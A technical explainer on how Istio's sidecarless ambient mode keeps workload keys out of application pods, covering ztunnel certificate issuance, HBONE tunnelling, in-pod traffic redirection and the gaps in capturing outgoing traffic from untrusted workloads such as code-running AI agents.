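# Keeping credentials outside the pod with sidecarless service meshes

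## What is a service mesh, and which credentials does its proxy hold?

A service mesh is a set of network proxies that carry the traffic between the programs of a distributed application. A proxy is a program that forwards traffic between the two ends of a connection. According to the overview of Istio, an open-source mesh that dates from 2017, the proxies intercept all network traffic and handle it as the operator has configured. They encrypt the traffic, establish which program is at each end and enforce rules about which programs may connect to which. The programs need little or no change, which is much of the appeal for a company with many services in several programming languages.

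A proxy uses a private key to prove the identity of the program it serves, and anyone who copies that key can impersonate the program. In the older layout, every program has its own proxy, called a sidecar, running beside it. Istio's newer ambient mode and similar designs replace the sidecars with one proxy process that all the programs on a machine share, and that process holds the keys. Where the keys are kept matters most when the program may be hostile, either because an attacker has broken into it or because nobody vetted its code. AI agents that run code they generate belong to the second group. According to *Solo Enterprise for Istio 1.30*, a release announcement from the vendor Solo.io, platform teams now run agents next to their ordinary services, and both need stronger controls than meshes have offered.

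### Pods, nodes and service accounts

Istio mostly runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and supervises programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine, physical or virtual, is called a node. The programs run in containers. A container is one or more ordinary Linux processes with their own filesystem, and the containers on a node normally share its operating system kernel. The smallest unit Kubernetes starts is a pod, which is one or more containers that always run together on the same node. Most pods have one main container, which runs the application. A busy node may run dozens of pods from unrelated teams.

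The containers in a pod share a network namespace, a Linux boundary that gives a group of processes its own interfaces, ports and firewall rules. So a pod has one network address, and its containers can reach one another at "localhost", as programs on a single computer do. Their filesystems stay separate, and by default a process in one container cannot list the processes in another. Kubernetes also uses "namespace" to mean a named group of objects in the cluster, such as everything that belongs to one team, and an operator who turns on a mesh "for a namespace" is using the word in this second sense.

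Every pod runs under a service account, the identity that Kubernetes gives to programs rather than people. Several pods may share one, as ten copies of the same web server normally would. Unrelated programs would also share one if an operator did not create separate accounts.

Suppose a shop runs two services in its cluster. `orders` manages the shopping basket, and `payments` charges customers' cards through an outside card processor. When a customer checks out, an `orders` pod sends a request to a `payments` pod, probably on another node. Without a mesh, that request may cross the network in plain text, and `payments` cannot reliably verify that it came from `orders` rather than another program in the cluster.

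### Certificates, mutual TLS and the SPIFFE ID

The mesh solves this with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS uses pairs of keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key can sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A certificate is a public document that ties a public key to a name. A certificate authority (CA) signs it, and every party that accepts the CA's signature accepts that the key belongs to that name.

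To get a certificate, a program typically generates a key pair and sends the public key to the CA with a request for a name. The CA checks that the requester may have that name, then returns the signed certificate. The program doesn't have to send the private key anywhere. In Istio, the CA is normally the control plane, a process named istiod.

When a browser connects to a bank over ordinary TLS, only the bank's server proves its identity. The server sends its certificate and signs part of the handshake with its private key. The browser checks that signature and the certificate authority's signature on the certificate. The two sides also agree on fresh session keys to encrypt the rest of the connection. In mutual TLS, the client proves its identity in the same way, so each side learns the other's certified name. The certificate is public and can't be used to impersonate its owner without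 the private key. Anyone who copies that key can sign new handshakes under the owner's name until the certificate expires.

The name in a mesh certificate usually follows SPIFFE, a standard for workload identities. A workload is simply a running program, whatever machine it happens to be on. Sun and Howard (2023), in *Introducing Rust-Based Ztunnel for Istio Ambient Service Mesh*, print a typical SPIFFE ID:

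`spiffe://cluster.local/ns/default/sa/sleep`

The first part, `cluster.local`, is the trust domain, where the identity is valid. Then come the Kubernetes namespace (`default`) and the service account (`sleep`). An operator can write a rule that admits connections only from this identity. The identity doesn't include the pod's name or network address, so the rule still works when Kubernetes replaces a pod, which happens often and changes the address.

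Istio's *Ambient data plane*, the reference page for the current design, treats each service account as one identity. Two pods that share an account therefore have the same SPIFFE ID, and *Solo Enterprise for Istio 1.30* notes that the mesh cannot use it to tell them apart. If a trustworthy program and an untrusted one run under the same account, a rule that admits the first also admits the second.

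### One request through two sidecars

A mesh has two halves. The control plane distributes configuration and certificates, and the data plane consists of the proxies through which the traffic flows. In the sidecar layout Istio adds a second container to each application pod, and in it runs Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. Each sidecar is a client of the certificate authority and obtains a certificate for the service account of its own pod. A request from `orders` to `payments` then goes like this:

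1. The `orders` application sends an ordinary unencrypted HTTP request to the address of `payments`. It has no mesh certificate and takes no part in the encryption.
2. Firewall rules in the pod's network namespace divert the connection to the Envoy container in the same pod.
3. That Envoy chooses one of the `payments` pods and opens a mutual TLS connection to it, signing its side of the handshake with the private key of `orders`.
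4. In the receiving pod, similar rules divert the incoming connection to the Envoy there. This second Envoy signs with the private key of `payments`, takes the SPIFFE ID from the caller's certificate and checks it against the operator's rules.
5. If the rules allow the call, the second Envoy decrypts the request and passes it to the `payments` application as plain HTTP. This last step never leaves the pod.

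The reply comes back along the same path. While the request is under way, the secrets lie in these places:

| Process | Pod | Secret in its memory |
|---|---|---|
| `orders` application | `orders` | No mesh key |
| Envoy sidecar | `orders` | Private key of `orders` |
| Envoy sidecar | `payments` | Private key of `payments` |
| `payments` application | `payments` | No mesh key, but the API key for the card processor |

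Neither application has a mesh key in its own memory, but each application's key is in the same pod, in the sidecar container. Istio's developers consider that too close. In *Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive*, Jackson, Kohavi and colleagues (2022) assume that an attacker who can run arbitrary code in the application can also take over the sidecar and its keys.

The sidecar handles traffic at two network levels, layer 4 and layer 7, and sidecarless designs separate these jobs. At layer 4, a proxy works with addresses, ports and a stream of bytes that it does not interpret. This is enough to encrypt a connection, verify the identity at the other end and decide whether `orders` may connect to `payments` on port 8080. At layer 7, the proxy parses the HTTP request inside the stream, with its method, path and headers. An operator who wants to let `orders` create a charge but not issue a refund needs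 layer 7, because both requests come from the same caller and arrive at the same port. The proxy also needs layer 7 to retry failed requests or send a tenth of all requests to a new version of the service. An Envoy sidecar can do all of this, but every pod carries the whole proxy even if its owner wants only encryption.

### Mesh keys and API credentials

The last row of the table contains a different kind of secret. The mesh key is the private key, with its certificate, that proves a workload's identity inside the mesh. An API credential is a token or key that an outside service accepts, such as the card processor's key in this example, a GitHub token, or the key a customer uses for paid calls to an AI model. A program may well need both, and they behave differently.

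The mesh's own CA certifies the mesh key, so the key is only useful for authenticating to parties that accept that CA. GitHub, for example, has no reason to accept a certificate for `cluster.local`. The proxy uses the key to sign a handshake, so the key never crosses the network. The proxy can do this at layer 4, without inspecting the application's data.

An outside company issues the API credential, and its servers accept it from whoever presents it, often from anywhere on the internet. Most such credentials are plain strings that the client sends with each request, usually in an HTTP header. To supply the string for the application, a proxy has to open the request and write into it, which is layer 7 work. If the application has already encrypted the request for the outside service, as programs normally do when they call a public API, the proxy can't write into it without changing which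 component encrypts it.

By default, a mesh issues, uses and renews the first kind of secret, mesh keys, without the application's involvement. It handles the second kind, API credentials, only if an operator configures it to. Otherwise the API credential sits in an environment variable or a file inside the application's container, as it would without a mesh, and both the application and anyone who takes it over can read it.

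Descriptions of ambient mode sometimes blur the distinction between the mesh's keys and the application's own secrets. Jackson and colleagues first observe that a compromised application exposes its credentials, secrets and keys, including those in mounted files and in memory. A few sentences later they conclude that in ambient mode, with no mesh component in the pod, compromise of the application "does not lead to the access of secrets". The conclusion follows for mesh keys, but not for the card processor's key, which stays in the `payments` container when the proxy moves out of the pod.

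### From sidecars to ambient mode

Ambient mode divides the sidecar's work between two proxies. Ztunnel, short for "zero-trust tunnel", is a layer 4 proxy that runs once on each node. It holds the mesh keys of the ambient pods on its node and encrypts their traffic. A waypoint is a layer 7 proxy that runs in its own pod. Operators add waypoints only where they want rules about HTTP requests, and each waypoint can serve one or more workloads.

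Istio introduced a mesh without sidecars mainly to simplify operation, rather than to protect keys from hostile applications. Its September 2022 announcement, *Introducing Ambient Mesh*, lists three complaints about sidecars. Installing or upgrading one meant restarting the application. Each sidecar needed enough memory and processor time reserved for its own pod's worst case, which left much of the cluster's capacity idle. And the sidecar's HTTP processing broke some applications that did not follow the HTTP standard closely. Jackson and colleagues, writing about the same launch, also give simpler operation as the primary goal and say that better security came with it. They argue that the two are connected, because a platform team can patch a shared proxy on its own schedule without waiting for each application team to restart its pods.

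The possible savings are large, though most published figures are estimates or come from interested parties. DevOpsCube's tutorial *Istio Architecture* uses a cost calculator to estimate the savings for a cluster of 10,000 pods on 100 nodes. Replacing 10,000 sidecars with 100 ztunnels reduced the estimated processor requirement from 1,000 virtual CPUs to between 20 and 74. These figures were calculated from assumed loads, not measured on a real cluster of that size. Sun (2024), in the project's announcement of general availability, quotes an engineering manager at Harri, who reported about 45% fewer running containers after the company switched from Amazon's App Mesh to ambient mode.

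The first ztunnel, from September 2022, was an Envoy proxy. By February 2023 the developers had replaced it with a new program written in Rust. Sun and Howard explain that Envoy's layer 7 features went unused in a layer 4 proxy, and that its configuration grew far too large. The developers tried a version in Go, but it missed their targets for speed and memory. They decided against C++ partly because it lacks memory safety, which protects against a common class of bugs that let attackers read or overwrite a program's memory. This protection matters for ztunnel because it holds other programs' private keys.

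Ambient mode reached beta in Istio 1.22, in May 2024. It became generally available in Istio 1.24 on 7 November 2024, 26 months after its announcement, when the project's technical committee marked ztunnel, waypoints and their APIs as Stable. As of autumn 2026, the newest minor release is Istio 1.31, from late August. Istio's *Feature Status* lists the core of ztunnel and of waypoints as Stable, but several additions have lower grades. For example, support for meshes that span several clusters on separate networks is in beta, and custom WebAssembly extensions for waypoints are in alpha. The criteria for the Stable label include test coverage of at least 90%, long-term compatibility and public disclosure of vulnerabilities, but none of the criteria measures how well a proxy withstands a hostile pod on its own node.

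Release 1.31 fixed a long list of problems in ambient mode, many of them affecting multi-cluster meshes. It also lets operators try a new waypoint on a fraction of the traffic first, and it adds a second kind of waypoint, based on the agentgateway proxy instead of Envoy. Ambient mode closed some gaps with sidecars only recently. *Closing the Gap* (Córdoba, 2026) dates full parity in request tracing to Istio 1.29, released in February 2026. Sidecars remain available, and Sun wrote when ambient mode became generally available that the project would keep supporting them.

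## How does a node proxy use a key that the pod never holds?

Ztunnel needs a private key and a certificate for each identity used by the ambient pods on its node. It also has its own identity, but Istio never uses that one for connections between workloads. When an `orders` pod calls a `payments` pod, the caller's certificate has the SPIFFE ID of `orders`, as it would with a sidecar. Ztunnel therefore has to obtain certificates for identities other than its own, and the certificate authority has to decide which identities each ztunnel may get certificates for.

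### How ztunnel obtains a certificate

With istiod as the authority, the exchange goes like this:

1. Ztunnel starts and connects to istiod, which sends it records of the workloads in the mesh. A record includes a workload's network address and its service account. From these records ztunnel determines which service accounts have a pod on its own node.
2. For each of these accounts, ztunnel creates a key pair and a certificate request that contains the public key and the account's SPIFFE ID.
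3. Ztunnel sends the request with its own service account token. This is a signed string that Kubernetes gives a pod as proof of the account it runs under.
4. The authority asks Kubernetes to verify the token. According to Istio's *Security Model*, the token must name `istio-ca` as its intended recipient, so a token meant for some other service doesn't work here.
5. The token also identifies the ztunnel pod, which tells the authority which node the request came from. The authority checks whether a pod with the requested service account runs on that node. If so, it signs the certificate. If not, it refuses.
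6. Ztunnel stores the certificate with the private key and uses both when a pod under that account opens or receives a connection.

The application takes no part in requesting the certificate, and the private key never enters its pod. When a new service account appears on the node, ztunnel puts a request for its certificate in a low-priority queue. If a connection needs the certificate before ztunnel reaches that request, ztunnel requests it immediately.

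### Why the authority checks the node

The authority's check is simpler in the sidecar layout. Each sidecar presents its own pod's token, and the authority takes the service account's name from it, as Istio described the process for release 1.3. A sidecar can therefore obtain only the name that Kubernetes has already given its pod. In ambient mode, the token contains the name of ztunnel's account, but the request is for `orders`. The two names differ in every legitimate request, so the authority can't simply reject a mismatch.

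If the certificate authority checked only that the caller was a ztunnel, an attacker who took over the ztunnel on a node running only a test program could request a certificate for `payments`. In a cluster of 100 nodes, taking over any one of the 100 ztunnels would let the attacker impersonate any workload in the mesh.

Hiding the names of the other workloads wouldn't help much, because a ztunnel needs their records to route connections, and it can hold many of them. According to Istio's *Upgrade Notes*, a ztunnel sends istiod a list of every workload record it holds when it reconnects, and at roughly 40,000 workloads this list can exceed istiod's default limit for one message.

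The node check limits the same attacker to the identities of pods on the captured node. Istio therefore calls the check critical and requires it from any other authority that issues certificates to ztunnel. *Security Model* compares the rule to the one for the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that runs on every node. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* explains that a kubelet may read only the pods assigned to its node and the secrets related to those pods.

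The check relies on information that ztunnel does not supply, because Kubernetes signs the token that ties ztunnel to a node and the authority keeps its own record of where pods run. The code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists a data type for this purpose that pairs a service account with a node. In a multi-cluster mesh, the authority keeps an index for each cluster and checks a request against the index for the cluster it came from.

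This protection depends on where Kubernetes places the pods. If it starts a `payments` pod on the captured node, the ztunnel there may obtain a `payments` certificate. To keep that identity off a node, an operator has to keep every pod that uses it off the node. When the last such pod leaves, the authority refuses further requests, but the certificate it has already issued remains valid until it expires.

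### One certificate per service account

Ztunnel requests one certificate for each service account on its node, no matter how many pods use the account. Ten `orders` pods on one node share a single certificate and private key. If `orders` pods run on three nodes, each node's ztunnel requests its own certificate, and all three certificates have the same SPIFFE ID.

Ztunnel replaces each certificate before it expires. Istio's current reference page for the data plane doesn't give a lifetime in hours, but *Ztunnel*, an Istio design note from May 2024, gives 24 hours as typical. An early Solo.io post, *understanding istio ambient ztunnel and secure overlay*, gives 12 hours as Istio's default rotation interval. The two figures are compatible if renewal happens about halfway through the lifetime. With a 24-hour certificate, an attacker who copies the key can use it for at most a day unless they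 also obtain a new certificate.

Istio 1.30 fixed a fault that let istiod issue workload certificates with later expiry dates than its own signing certificate. A program that checks the whole chain of signatures rejects a workload certificate once the signing certificate has expired, so the expiry date in the workload certificate could be wrong.

### One connection between two nodes

Suppose the shop's pods run on two nodes. A third service, `invoices`, also calls `payments`.

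| Node | Pod address | Service account | SPIFFE ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| node-1 | 10.0.1.11 | `orders` | `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/orders` |
| node-1 | 10.0.1.12 | `orders` | `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/orders` |
| node-2 | 10.0.2.21 | `payments` | `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/payments` |
| node-2 | 10.0.2.22 | `invoices` | `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/invoices` |

The ztunnel on node-1 holds one workload certificate, for `orders`. The ztunnel on node-2 holds two, for `payments` and `invoices`.

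#### Leaving node-1

The application in the first `orders` pod opens an unencrypted connection to the `payments` service on port 8080. Redirection inside the pod's network namespace delivers the connection to the ztunnel on node-1, which must select the key for the right pod. *Ambient Mesh*, a Solo.io post, explains that ztunnel has a listening socket inside each ambient pod's network namespace. ztunnel identifies the sending pod by the socket on which the connection arrives, so the application does not need to state its identity and cannot state a false one.

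The method fails if Istio matches a pod to the wrong network namespace. Istio 1.31 fixed a bug that caused this in the agent that sets up pods for the mesh. If a process from one pod was inside another pod's namespace while the agent was scanning, the agent could confuse the two pods, and ztunnel could then send traffic under the wrong identity. The agent now confirms that the namespace contains one of the pod's network addresses.

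Next, ztunnel looks up the destination. As a layer 4 proxy, it has only an address and a port, which it compares with the records from istiod. If the address is unknown or belongs to a program outside the mesh, ztunnel passes the connection on unchanged, without adding encryption. If the destination has a waypoint, ztunnel sends the connection there. In this example, `payments` has no waypoint, so ztunnel selects a `payments` pod, 10.0.2.21.

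#### The tunnel

The connection between the two nodes uses HBONE, short for HTTP-Based Overlay Network Environment. Istio's *HBONE* describes it as a combination of three existing standards: mutual TLS, HTTP/2 and HTTP CONNECT. HTTP/2 runs inside the mutual TLS connection and can carry many separate streams of data. Each stream begins with an HTTP CONNECT request for the proxy at the other end to relay bytes to a specified address.

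The ztunnel on node-1 opens this connection to port 15008 at the address of the `payments` pod, 10.0.2.21, not at the address of the other ztunnel. Redirection on node-2 then delivers the connection to the ztunnel there, which has to choose between its two certificates.

Ztunnel chooses which certificate to present by looking at the connection's original destination address. The client dialled 10.0.2.21, which belongs to a `payments` pod, so ztunnel presents the `payments` certificate. This also means the sender doesn't need to find out the address of the destination's ztunnel. Web servers with several certificates usually choose by the Server Name Indication (SNI), a field in which the client names the site it wants, but the TLS standard doesn't allow network addresses in that field. The design note mentions no other standard field that would work.

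During the handshake, the ztunnel on node-1 signs with the `orders` key and checks that the certificate it receives has the identity expected of the selected pod. According to *Security Model*, this check is stricter in ambient mode than with a sidecar, which accepts the identity of any pod behind the service.

#### The policy check and delivery

When the handshake ends, the ztunnel on node-2 has verified only that the caller has a valid mesh certificate. Any workload in the mesh can pass this check. The CONNECT request then arrives with the destination, 10.0.2.21 on port 8080, and ztunnel applies the operator's rules. A rule that admits only `cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/orders` allows this connection and rejects one from any other service account.

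If the rules allow the connection, ztunnel connects to the `payments` application, using the `orders` pod's address as the source. It answers the CONNECT request with HTTP status 200 and then copies bytes in both directions. The application receives plain HTTP that appears to come directly from 10.0.1.11.

By default, ztunnel also accepts unencrypted connections from programs outside the mesh, which arrive with no certified identity. The operator has to write a rule to block them, and it is enough for the rule to require an identity, whether a specific one or any at all.

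When a request passes through a waypoint, the destination's ztunnel receives the waypoint's identity instead of the original caller's, because the waypoint runs under its own service account and opens a second tunnel to the destination. That ztunnel accepts the request only if it comes from the waypoint, so the waypoint has to enforce any rule about the original caller. Since release 1.30, an operator can also configure the waypoint to pass the caller's SPIFFE ID to the application in an HTTP header.

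Ztunnel never interprets the HTTP request that the application sent. The readme for its source code, Istio's *Ztunnel*, lists "Terminating user HTTP traffic" as out of scope. A sample log entry in the readme includes the addresses and names at each end of a connection, the source's SPIFFE ID, the number of bytes sent and received, and the duration, but no HTTP method or path. An operator can use such a log to find out which account made a connection, but not what the program requested.

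### Two pods on the same node

Now suppose the `invoices` pod calls `payments`. Both pods run on node-2, so a single ztunnel handles both ends and holds both private keys.

Descriptions of this case differ. In the 2024 design note, ztunnel takes a "fast path" that turns the outgoing connection directly into an incoming one. Istio intended this to have the same result as ztunnel sending the request to itself. *Ambient Mesh* is apparently the later of the two, since it recommends a talk from KubeCon North America 2024. It says traffic within a node is handled the same way as traffic between nodes, with mutual TLS in both cases, and calls it a common misconception that local traffic goes unencrypted. Under either description, ztunnel applies the same layer 4 rules, so `invoices` can't avoid a rule against it by running on the same node as `payments`.

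Mutual TLS provides less protection between pods on the same node than between pods on different nodes. It keeps unencrypted traffic inside each pod's network namespace, which protects against a program that can observe the node's internal network. But it can't protect either pod from ztunnel, because the same ztunnel process signs for both sides of the handshake.

### Sharing a tunnel

A TLS handshake takes time and processing power, so ztunnel reuses HBONE connections. According to the design note, a new application connection can become another stream in an existing tunnel if both have the same source identity, destination identity and destination network address. Istio's *HBONE* also describes a dedicated tunnel for each pair of identities.

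If `invoices` and `orders` pods ran on the same node, they would use separate tunnels to the same `payments` pod, because their source identities differ. The two `orders` pods on node-1 have the same identity, so under the rule in the design note, their connections to 10.0.2.21 can share a tunnel. A later version of ztunnel could give each pod its own tunnel, for example by also grouping connections by the source pod's address, but both tunnels would still use the same certificate.

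Sharing a tunnel doesn't give pods access to each other's data, because ztunnel holds the tunnel's encryption keys and keeps each connection in its own HTTP/2 stream. But the pods depend on ztunnel to return each stream to the right place, and proxies do sometimes misroute connections. Istio 1.30 fixed one such error in the Envoy-based gateways that connect clusters, where faulty connection pooling occasionally sent HBONE connections to the wrong service.

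The ztunnel on node-2 can't tell the two `orders` pods apart by SPIFFE ID, even if they use separate tunnels, because they share an identity. Separate service accounts would give the pods separate certificates and tunnels, and the operator could then write different rules for each pod.

### Certificates from istio-csr

Many companies already manage certificates with cert-manager, a Kubernetes tool that gets them from public or private authorities and renews them. Its companion program, istio-csr, receives Istio's certificate requests and passes them to cert-manager, so a company can use its own authority instead of the one in istiod.

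Ambient mode required a change to istio-csr, because ztunnel requests certificates in names other than its own. Version 0.12 added a list of service accounts "permitted to use node authentication", according to the istio-csr release notes. For an ordinary installation, the list contains only `istio-system/ztunnel`. Istio's own certificate authority takes a similar list, according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

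The list determines who may request certificates for other workloads, and the node check limits which workloads they may request them for. Venafi's *start using istio csr to manage certificates in istio ambient* describes only the first check. istio-csr confirms that the caller is a trusted node account, then creates the request in cert-manager as it does for sidecars. A Solo.io tutorial from November 2024, *Secure your workloads with cert-manager in Istio’s ambient mode using istio-csr*, states that the authority also rejects identities that are not running on the node, but it demonstrates only a successful request. An operator who replaces Istio's authority should therefore confirm that a request for an identity from another node fails.

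The tutorial also shows why istio-csr has to make this decision itself. Cert-manager records istio-csr as the requester regardless of which ztunnel made the original request, so cert-manager can't use that field to identify the node the request came from.

In the tutorial's example, ztunnel obtains a certificate for a sample program as soon as the operator adds the program's namespace to the mesh. The certificate is valid for one hour, compared with 24 hours in Istio's design note. If the certificate authority rejects the request, ztunnel logs the SPIFFE ID it could not obtain and an authentication error. A short lifetime leaves less time to use a stolen key, but ztunnel must contact the authority more often to renew its certificates.

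### Certificates from SPIRE

SPIRE, an open-source identity system that implements the SPIFFE standard, can check more than a pod's service account and node before issuing a certificate. A central SPIRE server signs certificates, and a SPIRE agent runs on each node. An administrator registers each identity with a set of conditions. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives the example of a `payments` identity. The machine must belong to a specific Amazon security group, and the pod must be in the `payments` namespace, run under the service account `pay-svc`, and have a container from a specific image.

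SPIRE tests such conditions through attestation, which means collecting facts about a machine or program and comparing them with the registered conditions. It first attests the node. On Amazon's cloud, the agent sends the server an identity document that Amazon issues for the machine. The server verifies the document, asks Amazon for details such as the machine's security group, and returns the list of identities that may run on that node. This step limits each agent to a set of identities, which is similar to the purpose of Istio's node check.

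When a program requests its identity over a local socket, the agent attests the workload, so the program doesn't need a password or token. The agent gets information about the calling process from the Linux kernel and about its pod from the kubelet. If this information matches a registered identity, the agent creates a key pair, has the server sign a certificate, and gives the program both the certificate and the private key. Vega gives the certificate's default lifetime as one hour.

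In that standard arrangement, the program receives its own private key. In ambient mode, ztunnel gets the key and certificate from the SPIRE agent on the workload's behalf, so the key stays out of the pod. *Kubernetes Identity the Right Way with SPIRE and Ambient*, a Solo.io post, describes ztunnel as a trusted delegate of SPIRE. Ztunnel identifies the pod that needs a certificate, SPIRE attests the pod, and ztunnel receives the key and certificate only if the two results match. SPIRE's conditions can include the container image, so it can give different identities to two pods that share a service account.

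The post claims that this agreement effectively eliminates "confused deputy" problems, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its broad powers on the attacker's behalf. A second check helps if ztunnel has matched a pod to the wrong identity, but it helps less if the node is compromised, because ztunnel and the SPIRE agent both run there. Solo.io sells the integration as part of its commercial version of Istio, and the *Security* page of its documentation marks it as Enterprise.

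SPIRE's workload attestation is only as reliable as the facts that the agent collects on the node. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that an attacker with full administrative control of a node can falsify these facts and obtain the identities of other workloads there. Unit 42 had not seen this in real attacks.

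## How is a pod's traffic captured, and when does capture fail?

Ztunnel can apply a pod's identity only to connections that reach it, so Istio has to divert the pod's connections to ztunnel. Istio calls this step traffic redirection, or traffic capture. Istio's *Ztunnel traffic redirection* treats this step as critical to security because a connection that bypasses ztunnel also bypasses the operator's rules.

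### What is outside the pod and what is inside

In ambient mode, ztunnel runs in its own pod and keeps private keys in its memory there. Since a redesign in 2024, however, it has opened its listening sockets, the endpoints where it accepts connections, inside the application pod's network namespace. The firewall rules that divert traffic to these sockets are in that namespace too. Descriptions of ambient mode often place ztunnel entirely outside the application's pod, which is wrong for the sockets.

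The application and ztunnel therefore share a network namespace but have separate processes, memory and filesystems. The application can send data to ztunnel's sockets but can't read ztunnel's memory or files, where a copy of the key would be.

Linux makes this arrangement possible because a process can create a socket in a network namespace other than its own, provided it has a reference to that namespace. On each node, an Istio program called `istio-cni`, the node agent, supplies the reference. When Kubernetes starts a new `orders` pod, the steps are:

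1. The cluster's main network plugin gives the pod its address and connects it to the network. Kubernetes clusters use many such plugins, known as CNI plugins after the Container Network Interface standard.
2. A small Istio plugin runs next. It notifies the node agent of the new pod and holds up the pod's start until the agent has finished.
3. The node agent enters the pod's network namespace and writes the redirection rules.
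4. The agent passes ztunnel a file descriptor for the namespace. A file descriptor is a handle that lets a process use an object managed by the kernel.
5. Ztunnel opens ports 15001, 15006 and 15008 in the namespace and starts a task for the pod. This task runs inside the same ztunnel process as the tasks for every other pod on the node.
6. The pod finishes starting, and its traffic flows through ztunnel.

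If the pod is already running when an operator adds it to the mesh, Kubernetes notifies the node agent, which then carries out steps 3 to 5. The application doesn't have to restart.

Each port receives a different kind of traffic:

| Port | Traffic that the rules divert to it | What ztunnel does |
|---|---|---|
| 15001 | TCP connections leaving the pod | Looks up the destination and selects a tunnel, if there is one |
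| 15008 | HBONE tunnels arriving from the mesh | Verifies the caller's certificate and applies the rules |
| 15006 | TCP connections arriving on any other port | Applies the rules to a caller without a certified identity |

Ztunnel opens each outgoing tunnel in the network namespace of the pod that made the connection, so the packets have that pod's address and look to the rest of the node as if the pod had encrypted them itself.

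### Why Istio moved the rules into the pod

The alpha release of early 2023 redirected traffic in the node's network namespace. By default, it used iptables, a standard Linux tool for firewall rules, and carried packets to ztunnel through Geneve, a tunnelling protocol. Istio also offered a version based on eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel. This version was somewhat faster in the project's own tests.

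Both versions worked in the same place as the cluster's network plugin, which caused conflicts. According to Istio, the plugin's configuration could disrupt the redirection, and Istio's configuration could stop the plugin from enforcing network policies, the Kubernetes rules that limit which addresses and ports a pod may use. There were too many plugins to write special code for each, and some didn't send packets through the node's network namespace. Switching entirely to eBPF wouldn't have solved the problem, because there was no standard way to safely combine eBPF programs from different projects.

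Sidecars never had this difficulty because they redirect traffic inside the pod. The developers copied that approach while keeping the ztunnel process outside the pod, and made it the default for ambient mode in Istio 1.21. They reported good results on Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's managed Kubernetes services, and with the Calico and Cilium network plugins.

The move improved security by keeping unencrypted traffic out of the node's network namespace on its way to ztunnel and by letting the network plugin enforce its policies without interference. But the redirection rules are now in a namespace that the application also uses, so they are reliable only if the application lacks the privileges to change them.

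### The conditions for reliable capture

Linux divides an administrator's powers into capabilities, which an operator can grant to a container separately. The NET_ADMIN capability lets a process change the interfaces and firewall rules of its network namespace. Istio's *Security Best Practices* warns that an application may be able to remove the redirection rules around its sidecar. That warning concerns sidecars, but the in-pod rules of ambient mode need the same protection. An untrusted pod must therefore run without NET_ADMIN. It should also run without NET_RAW, which lets a process build its own network packets, and without privileged mode, which grants every capability.

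In ambient mode, the application pod needs no network privileges for the mesh because the node agent has them instead. According to its readme, the agent drops all capabilities at startup and takes back only those it needs, including NET_ADMIN, NET_RAW and the broad SYS_ADMIN. In the sidecar layout, a pod needs a setup container with NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW unless the operator installs the node agent.

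The pod must also have its own network namespace. A pod started on the host's network uses the node's namespace directly, so Istio has no separate namespace in which to place the rules, and the pod can't join the ambient mesh. Until Istio release 1.31, the node agent wrongly treated these pods as eligible. Kubernetes' built-in pod security standards can block a pod from starting if it requests NET_ADMIN, privileged mode or the host's network.

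Finally, an untrusted program must not control its own enrolment in the mesh. The node agent adds a pod if the pod or its Kubernetes namespace has the label `istio.io/dataplane-mode=ambient`, unless the pod's own label is set to `none`. Anyone who can create pods or edit their labels can therefore decide whether Istio captures those pods' traffic. An operator should withhold these permissions from an untrusted program's service account.

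These conditions apply to ordinary containers. Sandboxes such as gVisor and Kata Containers give a program its own network stack or kernel, which can change how the rules work.

### Escaped traffic inside and outside the mesh

For a pod in the mesh, Istio redirects all incoming TCP traffic to the proxy and applies the operator's rules before delivery. It does not guarantee this for outgoing traffic. The difference matters less inside the mesh because Istio enforces its rules at the receiving end. Istio's security model accepts that a program may be able to bypass its own proxy, but requires that it cannot bypass another pod's.

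If a connection from `orders` to `payments` bypasses ztunnel on the way out, it arrives at the `payments` pod as plain TCP, and the pod's redirection rules send it to port 15006. The connection has no certificate to prove that it came from `orders`, so ztunnel rejects it if an access rule admits only that identity. If `payments` has no rule that requires an identity, ztunnel accepts the connection by default.

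An escaped connection has lost its mesh identity, but servers on the internet don't require a mesh certificate, so it can still reach any outside address that the cluster's network allows. An operator who wants to stop a hostile program from sending data out therefore can't rely on the mechanism that protects `payments`.

Even perfect capture would not stop a pod from reaching unknown destinations, because ztunnel forwards those connections unchanged. A connection from `orders` to an arbitrary website may pass through port 15001 and still reach the website. Ztunnel can log the connection but doesn't block it by default.

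### UDP and DNS

The redirection covers TCP, but *Security Best Practices* states that Istio doesn't capture UDP or ICMP (the protocol behind `ping`). The rules that Istio prints for a sample ambient pod also match only TCP. This gap affects ordinary software as well as hostile programs, because UDP carries many kinds of traffic, including HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol.

DNS, which translates names such as `api.example.com` into network addresses, is now an exception. Istio 1.25 made DNS capture the default for ambient pods, covering both UDP and TCP on port 53. Existing pods kept their old rules until someone restarted them or turned on a repair function in the node agent. The release notes for Istio 1.29 list the same default again, along with enabling the repair function, so the setting is worth checking in releases between the two. An annotation can turn off DNS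 capture for a single pod.

Capturing DNS lets ztunnel identify an outside service by name, which matters because many websites may share one address. When an operator registers a host outside the mesh in an Istio record called a ServiceEntry, ztunnel can answer lookups for that host with a placeholder address reserved for it. When a program connects to that address, ztunnel can identify the host and send the connection to an egress gateway, a proxy that handles traffic leaving the cluster. Without DNS capture, ServiceEntries and waypoints for outgoing traffic may stop working.

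For a pod whose redirection rules are in place, the result is:

| Outgoing traffic | Does it pass through ztunnel? | Does it have the pod's mesh identity? |
|---|---|---|
| TCP to another pod in the mesh | Yes | Yes |
| TCP to a registered host behind an egress gateway | Yes | Yes, as far as the gateway |
| TCP to an unknown address | Yes, unchanged | No |
| DNS on port 53 | Yes, by default in current releases | No |
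| Other UDP, and ICMP | No | No |

### Settings that restrict outgoing traffic

Istio's `REGISTRY_ONLY` setting for sidecars blocks connections to services the operator hasn't registered. *Security Best Practices* calls it best-effort and recommends it only for preventing accidental dependencies, since a program that bypasses its sidecar also bypasses the setting. Operators often mistake the setting for a security control.

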